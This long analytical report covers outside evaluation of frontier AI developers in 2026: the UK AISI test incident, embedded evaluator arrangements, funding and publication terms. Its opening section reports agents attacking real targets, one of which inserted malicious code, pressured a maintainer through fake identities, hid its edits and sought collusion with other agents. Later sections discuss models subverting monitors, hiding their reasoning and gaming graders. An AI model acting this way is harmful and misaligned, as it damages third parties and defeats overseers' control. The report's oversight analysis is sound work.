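UK AISI's case is the clearest example of an outside evaluator causing an incident. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

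In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

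The activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It had no system designed to monitor the agents while they worked.

AISI accepted much of the responsibility. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed open internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agents to conclude that they could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so this mistake was only part of the cause.

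The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without limits on their network access. Because the filters were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI had already addressed part of this criticism by explaining that such settings were common in frontier evaluations. That makes the mistake easier to understand, but it also suggests that other evaluators may have taken the same risk.

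AISI has since added controls on internet access and said it would introduce monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It also planned to check that every task can be solved within the rules and to ask METR for an independent review of the incident. GitHub, where much of the activity took place, helped remove what the agents had left behind. AISI later used what it had learned about such attacks to test GPT-6 Astra in simulation.

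Responsibility for Anthropic's incidents is less clear, because Anthropic was running its own evaluations in someone else's environment. Anthropic and the environment's operator could both have checked whether the system was connected to the internet. The incidents went back to April, and a harmful software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

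Anthropic paused external cyber testing, then resumed it with security requirements for outside evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Evaluators therefore have to keep models away from the public as well as protect a developer's secrets. This could favour larger organisations, which can more easily afford the extra security.

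These incidents are a good reason for stricter rules on how evaluators run tests, but a weak reason to leave testing to developers, since OpenAI's own test led to the largest attack of the three, even though its environment was meant to be closed. Evaluators can also make some tests much safer without making them less useful. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the error in its router settings gave the models a head start inside a simulated network but put nobody outside it at risk.

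## How much access evaluators get at Anthropic and OpenAI

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days inside OpenAI, a total of 18 working days. Apollo Research has since agreed to send six people there for four months, which is about 500 working days if all of them work full time. Anthropic has let METR staff work inside the company, with no announced end date.

Anthropic gave one organisation broad access to its internal systems, while OpenAI gave four organisations narrower access, each for its own subject. The table compares the terms that the companies and evaluators have published.

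| Arrangement | People and time | Open to evaluators | Closed or restricted | Whom they may speak to | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | METR, across Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
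| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons; internal messaging | Staff on OpenAI's approved list; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with anyone else | Both sides agreed four claims |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one training run | Other training runs, in the first phase; internal messaging | Not clear | METR, within the chosen run |
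| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026; number of people not announced | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Anything more, unless OpenAI agrees; internal messaging | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones | Agreed subject: how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The internal workings of models in training | Internal messaging | Not clear | Mainly the needs of OpenAI's researchers |

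### METR at Anthropic

The six METR staff have Anthropic hardware and office space, Reuters reported when the company announced the arrangement on 15 October 2026. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reported in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, the risks that a model will not pursue the aims its developers intended.

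In its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR could miss a problem if nobody thought to hand over the relevant file. An evaluator with an employee's access can read about a failed experiment, open the records and ask whoever ran it what happened. Darin Fredde of the security firm Ridge Security told Global Security Mag that asking someone to review your homework is different from "letting them see how you arrived at the answers".

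The ban on information about model architecture may make it harder for an evaluator to judge how well people can monitor a model, because some designs could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR can still test for that ability without knowing the design, but it would have to detect the ability before it could ask whether the design caused it.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest.

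| Tier | Access | Freedom to publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, among others |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | Reuters named nobody |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage and came with more limited rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

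The tiers make more sense as a measure of how far Anthropic trusts each organisation than as protection against leaks, because evaluators that see more also have more freedom to publish. METR sees far more of Anthropic's secrets than SecureBio does, yet of the two only SecureBio needs permission to publish. Details about biological weapons can be dangerous in themselves, which may justify the rule for SecureBio, but the rule would also apply to a first-tier evaluator studying something harmless. A new evaluator therefore has both the least evidence and the least freedom to publish, and readers will find its reports hardest to judge.

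METR published its report on the speed of Anthropic's research on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. According to Boise State Public Radio, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI without human help, and some people in the field called for new regulation. METR may have started this work before its staff were embedded, so the report is weak evidence for the value of embedding.

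### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, the assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and conversations with the staff responsible. A year earlier, OpenAI had said that by default it gave assessors models that were intended for the public or ready for production, with deeper access, such as to helpful-only models, when a test required it. The pilot is therefore a large step for OpenAI, and it extends outside checks to models in training and in use inside the company.

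METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful results, so a model that succeeds by cheating may learn to cheat. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can question saved versions of the model and read its training records. METR chooses what to investigate within that run, subject to agreed limits on access and resources.

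This covers part of what OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face investigation, whose terms ruled out examining how the agents' behaviour arose in training. But the run that METR will study may not be the one that produced the attackers. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor its models. The two organisations had recently stress-tested those systems.

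**Transluce** will assess the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. If the tests are poor, OpenAI could train a deceptive model without noticing. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, their raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts, and some of Transluce's own tools.

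Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so refusing a reasonable request would bring OpenAI bad publicity. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses, which are the models the public is least able to examine. Both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.

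**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi said this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", which seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to help outsiders check OpenAI's claims, so the pilot has three independent assessments rather than four.

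### How Apollo turns a safety claim into a test

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to them or their successors. A model might, for instance, switch off a monitor or tamper with the data used to train the next model. This question is narrower than whether a developer's models ever secretly work against it. A developer's claim that they never do can't be tested as it stands, because it covers every model, every situation and every kind of secret act.

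OpenAI and Apollo divided the question into four claims. In the table, the second and third columns give illustrations rather than Apollo's own criteria.

| Claim | What would count against it | What an assessor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | The model earned rewards in training while evading a control | Parts of the training that the assessor could not see |
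| Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion | The model tries to deceive or disable its overseers in a test | Behaviour that appears only when the model thinks nobody is testing it |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A record of an attempt, whether or not OpenAI's monitors flagged it | Attempts that left no record |
| People could detect the reasoning behind subversion | The model subverts a control without any sign of it in its written reasoning | Reasoning that the model never writes down |

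Each claim makes up for a weakness in another. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, so the second claim could be true of a dangerous model. Training records help because they show what OpenAI rewarded, regardless of how the model behaves in tests. In earlier related work, Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. Researchers can see such a trend only by comparing checkpoints from different stages of training.

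The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model made five attempts at subversion during internal use. If monitors had a 90% chance of noticing each one, the chance that they missed all five would be 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the model had made no such attempts. If they had only a 20% chance, the chance that they missed all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33%, and a clean record would be weak evidence. Even these figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a model that had found one way to avoid notice could use it every time.

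The first claim is the hardest to establish with limited access, because it covers everything the model learned from. For that stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo relevant training data, saved checkpoints, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and computing power to run its own tests. But if OpenAI limits Apollo to part of one model's training, as Apollo's Alex Meinke said in December and OpenAI disputed, Apollo could conclude at most that this part did not encourage subversion. Apollo's agreement lets it explain such limits publicly, so readers should be able to see how much of the original claim its findings support.

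Apollo plans one report on training and another on the other three claims. Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest, and Transluce's six weeks would end in mid-January.

### Altman's promise and METR's proposals

Transluce, one of the four chosen assessors, says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. It has no obvious reason to understate the access it got.

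Critics objected most to the rules on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo's staff can speak freely only to people whom OpenAI has approved. If another OpenAI employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx also said that no assessor could read OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors could investigate and had given each one different terms.

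Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable, according to thezvi. Tomek Korbak, one of the employees OpenAI dismissed, was the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the pilot treated auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*. Korbak has a grievance against the company, but the published terms support his description, because the assessors work on agreed subjects with selected materials.

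OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad said that OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally.

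The lack of standards explains why OpenAI would start with a pilot and why the terms differ between assessors. It explains the approved list less well, because Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it encouraged its staff to talk to METR as colleagues a month earlier. OpenAI has a reason to be careful, since METR and Apollo also test its rivals' models. But Anthropic had the same problem with METR, and it kept its model architecture secret while leaving conversations open.

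The process for adding names helps an assessor that already knows which expert it needs. It helps much less when an employee wants to raise a concern quietly, because OpenAI would learn of the contact first. This matters more because, according to a dismissed colleague of Korbak's, OpenAI staff had become afraid to talk to outsiders.

METR's proposals, published in October 2026, a day before Anthropic announced its tiers, give a more precise standard than the word "employee". Reuters reported that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR said evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, as an employee who studies similar questions.

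| What METR asked for | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Code and infrastructure, as for an employee on similar work | Close to it, except for model architecture | Some source code and training data; METR's own assessment covers one run |
| Private interviews with staff | Staff encouraged to share information; no published rule on privacy | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not approved |
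| Timely publication | METR needs no approval | OpenAI can review reports and request redactions first |
| Openness about limits | METR will describe its scope and access | Apollo and Transluce may explain how limits affected their conclusions |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The pilot is closest to METR's proposals on openness about limits and furthest on private interviews.

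A narrow assignment lets a team prepare and lets readers tell whether it answered its question. But OpenAI also said it wanted assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as ITPro reported, and an agreed list of questions is badly suited to that because it can only cover failures that OpenAI and its assessors have already thought of. METR's freedom to set its own priorities within a training run partly solves this problem, as does the right to ask for more, which got the Hugging Face investigators a fuller set of records.

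Even thezvi, who thought the pilot fell short of Altman's promise, welcomed it because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and valuable questions. Both judgements fit the evidence, because OpenAI's assessors can see more than outsiders could a year ago but have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic.

### Six people in a company of thousands

Even with unrestricted access, evaluators would have far too much to read. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs pointed out that "employee-level access means employee-level volume". Six people who try to read every risk review, training document and incident report while designing their own tests will spend most of their time reading and will leave some problems unreviewed.

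The records of AI agents make this worse because they can run to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six people reading full time could finish about five records of that length in a 40-hour week. Evaluators therefore have to use AI to search the rest, as the investigators did at OpenAI, and then check for the AI's mistakes.

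Choosing projects at random would not work well either. If 1% of a company's internal projects have a serious hidden problem and the evaluators have time to examine 30 projects, the chance that they find at least one problem is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. They can improve the odds by starting with the riskiest projects. A tip from an employee who knows where a problem is would improve the odds much more, so the rules on conversations with staff matter a lot for a small team. Six people who can talk freely to staff could find more than a larger group that can only talk to people on a list.

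The comparison with thousands of employees also exaggerates the task. Many of those employees sell products or look after customers, and evaluators have little reason to examine their work. Evaluators need to cover the much smaller group that trains, tests and monitors the most capable models, although the AI agents working for that group add to the amount of work to review.

A team of six can therefore check a few important claims thoroughly, as Apollo plans to do, but it cannot vouch for a whole company. Krell suggested judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. That is a reasonable test, though METR and similar groups may not have enough trained people to send.

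### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI could comply with the White House accord without letting any evaluator into their offices, so signing it is weak evidence of how much access they give evaluators.

Google and Meta had already shown outsiders more than their own publications suggest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an exercise that included Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not xAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR tested the models, wrote each company a private report, and then published a joint report that included only the unpublished details the companies had approved.

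This exercise examined companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. It therefore covered models in internal use months before the Hugging Face attack. METR had less opportunity than an embedded team to follow up on its findings because it relied on information the companies chose to share. But the exercise requires far fewer evaluators, so it could be a realistic first step for developers that are not ready to embed outside evaluators.

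## Who pays, who chooses and who decides what is published

METR's joint report on Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI included only the unpublished details that those companies had approved. A developer can influence an outside evaluator by controlling the report, paying for the work, choosing who does it, or deciding whether to invite the evaluator back.

Auditors distinguish independence of mind, which means letting nothing compromise their judgement, from independence in appearance. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office quotes a definition of the second as avoiding anything that would lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to doubt that judgement. Readers of an evaluation cannot know what the evaluators were thinking, so they have to judge their independence by appearances, such as who paid for the work and who could change the text.

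### Where the money comes from

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR does not need developers' fees to survive because donors support it. It received about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, according to CNBC.

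An evaluator that refuses fees can still have ties to developers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed some ties itself. It works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff, NPR reported. METR also doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses when it runs companies' products. It acknowledged that this, along with its access to unreleased models, gives it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

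Anthropic pays Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic said it did this because the work was important and urgent and there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. In the long term, it wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity in this area, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Spread evenly, $1 billion would be $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its six months. Some of Anthropic's investment may pay for things other than Accenture's evaluations.

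Accenture and Anthropic's other business together is a bigger problem than the fee. Under a partnership announced in December 2025, they run a joint business group that encourages companies to adopt Anthropic's tools. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unreliable, their colleagues would find it harder to sell services built on Claude. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, where it earned more from consulting than from auditing. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture referred it to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the conflict, and Anthropic did not respond. In Accenture's favour, the deal is not exclusive. Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, and a reputation for going easy on Anthropic would make that work less credible.

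It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the assessors in its November pilot. The coverage by Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio does not mention payment. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had sometimes paid private consultants for testing, but that payment never depended on what they found.

A flat fee prevents a developer from buying a particular result, but the evaluator still wants the next contract. If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years, a harsh report that ended the relationship would cost it $10 million. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

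The owners of any evaluator that a developer might buy have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information relayed by Zvi Mowshowitz. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners care about more than money. This incentive matters less for Goodfire than it would for Apollo or METR, because Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

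### Who picks the evaluator

A developer that chooses its evaluator can influence the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose a model has a serious hidden flaw, and four evaluators have methods that would find it 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. If the developer chose at random, the chance of finding the flaw would be 50%. If it used the evaluators' past work to pick the one least likely to find flaws, the chance would fall to 20%.

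Anthropic and OpenAI do not seem to have chosen evaluators for their leniency. METR told Anthropic in early 2026 that the company's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in October Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. OpenAI chose METR after METR had described widespread cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and helped expose the scale of the Hugging Face attack. But a company facing lawsuits and public anger has a strong reason to pick respected critics, and it might choose differently once the attention fades.

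In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. A company has good security reasons to vet people who will see its code, but this power would also let it exclude a researcher who had criticised it.

Evaluators have little power to resist such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can "almost dictate terms". An evaluator that refuses bad terms may lose the work to one that accepts them.

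The field's small size also makes it difficult to separate evaluators completely from developers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom estimated that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and used to work on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met company staff during their careers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

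In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI considered barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks, Reuters reported. An evaluation organisation with only one team would then depend on a single developer, which would give it more reason to please that developer, and it would lose the chance to compare how rivals handle the same risk. If the ban covered only the individuals with access, a larger organisation could still send different people to each company.

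### The wish to be invited back

METR does not need developers' money, but it cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly," that they give something up in return for privileged access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that worry about deterring other developers had influenced how they wrote their report.

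Government evaluators also depend on developers for access to models. British taxpayers fund UK AISI, so no company can threaten its budget, but Anthropic gave it only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to help them, so it caused alarm when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation.

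Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but that it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its secrets, and he denied leaking any.

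Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to revoke it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

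The two accounts partly agree. OpenAI said the mishandling went beyond the work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was part of the problem. The accounts differ on whether the employees shared anything they should have kept secret. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. METR might know what it received, but it declined to comment.

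Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Instead, OpenAI announced an agreement with METR in November, although for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. The dismissals may affect other employees for longer. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expected people to speak less freely whatever the truth was. Employees who cannot tell which conversations might get them fired have good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. A written rule on what staff may share with evaluators would help whichever account of the dismissals is right.

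### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of Reuters' sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

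Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

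Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who may have had a stake in the negotiations. But neither reply is a full denial. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports is a form of editorial control, and OpenAI denied only that it sought approval over the "full text". An embedded evaluator works mostly with unpublished information, so a company that controls that information can control much of the report without approving all of it. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and developers already used contracts of this kind in some cases.

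### The rules that resulted

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions. After its comments, the three METR researchers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all their conclusions. According to Reuters, Anthropic said on 15 October, five days before the review came out, that it could no longer veto METR's findings and could require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR could question in public without revealing the redacted content.

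The first large test of redaction was METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to a notice in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Redactions on that scale are hard to call narrow, however the agreement defines the term.

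The redactions withheld a good deal from readers. METR found that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might stop research from speeding up further, which readers need to predict what happens next. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That gives readers more reason to doubt METR's summary, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently and had no opportunity to try.

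But Anthropic did not suppress unwelcome conclusions. On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a finding that a company with a veto might have been tempted to block.

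The table compares the terms of four projects at the two companies.

| Project | What the developer could do | What evaluators could reveal about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Veto publication; redact any part | Reported that Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact any unpublished information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
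| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad public summary | Nothing about particular redactions |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions; decline to confirm what staff said | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's terms also became more open. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received only a summary, according to Channel NewsAsia. METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions on their own, though they expected more openness in future. Under the November agreement, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

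Apollo's agreement includes an unusual rule about conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo has three options:

1. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it finds the gap, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction.
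2. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI agrees, Apollo can publish the claim with the company's formal confirmation.
3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say that it did, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who misremember. Attestation can also strengthen a report, because a company that has formally confirmed a fact cannot easily dismiss it later as one engineer's mistake.

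However, asking for an attestation can expose the source. If only four people knew about the monitor, OpenAI could guess who had talked, so an evaluator might prefer not to ask. The rule is also weakest for things that leave no records, such as a manager pressing staff to rush a test. Apollo would then depend on OpenAI to confirm something embarrassing, though readers would at least learn from a published refusal that a question remained open.

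### The developers' case for confidentiality

The most obvious reason for confidentiality is the risk of leaks to rivals. Technology companies routinely require the firms they work with to keep information confidential, and Anthropic and OpenAI ask much the same of evaluators.

There is also a safety argument for secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's study were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast should not want Anthropic to publish methods that would help others go faster. Anthropic also gains commercially from keeping its methods secret, but the argument may still be right.

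Staff may also describe problems more frankly in internal assessments if they expect them to stay confidential. NTIA, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, accepted that outside pressure could be "counter-productive to the goal of rigorous self-examination", but concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough because people may be too forgiving when they evaluate their own work.

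These arguments support keeping some facts secret, but they are a weaker reason to let the developer alone decide which ones. Reuters reported that the information companies consider most valuable can also be what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For instance, figures on how a company divides its computing power could help a rival plan its research, but could also help the public judge whether a shortage of computing power will slow research down. When a fact is useful to both rivals and the public, the company has a reason to keep it secret.

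An evaluator that has seen the unredacted text can help settle such cases. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the original text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, so it could tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and their number had passed 200 by October. According to AFP, they wanted evaluating organisations, at a minimum, to meet three conditions:

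- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them.
- They should not have "other significant commercial business" with those companies.
- They should not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

The letter also called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, Reuters reported.

The conditions allow a developer to pay an evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Anthropic's fee to Accenture could therefore meet the third condition, but the two companies' joint business group seems to breach the second. METR appears to meet all three. The conditions do not cover its personal ties, or its free use of developers' products unless that use counts as a reward for favourable findings. If Goodfire had accepted OpenAI's money, it would have failed the first condition.

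### Which remedies address which problem

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or government funding | Dependence on a developer's fees | The developer's power over selection, access and redactions |
| Waiting periods before people move between developers and evaluators | Individuals' hopes of a job, and loyalty to a former employer | Fees, access and redactions |
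| Disclosure of conflicts | Readers' ignorance of financial and personal ties | The ties themselves |
| An open statement of what the developer withheld | Readers' ignorance of gaps in the report | The missing evidence, and the developer's power over selection and access |

Pooled funding would not cost much. Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately thorough audit, checking five developers might cost about $5 million, or several times that if the audits were more demanding. Agreeing on who runs the pool would be harder than funding it. If developers appointed its managers, they could still collectively favour lenient evaluators, and a government could have its own favourites.

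In a small field, waiting periods could exclude the people who know a company best. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and the three dismissed researchers would be unusually well qualified to evaluate OpenAI. Keeping former employees off their old company's assessments for a year or two would be a more sensible compromise than keeping them out of the field.

Voluntary disclosure can make the most open evaluator look the worst. Critics can cite METR's shared office and its staff's friendships because METR disclosed them, but they have less to cite about an evaluator that discloses nothing. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, partly solves this by asking every organisation that adopts it the same questions about conflicts. It would be fairer still if every developer required all its evaluators, including consulting firms, to answer them.

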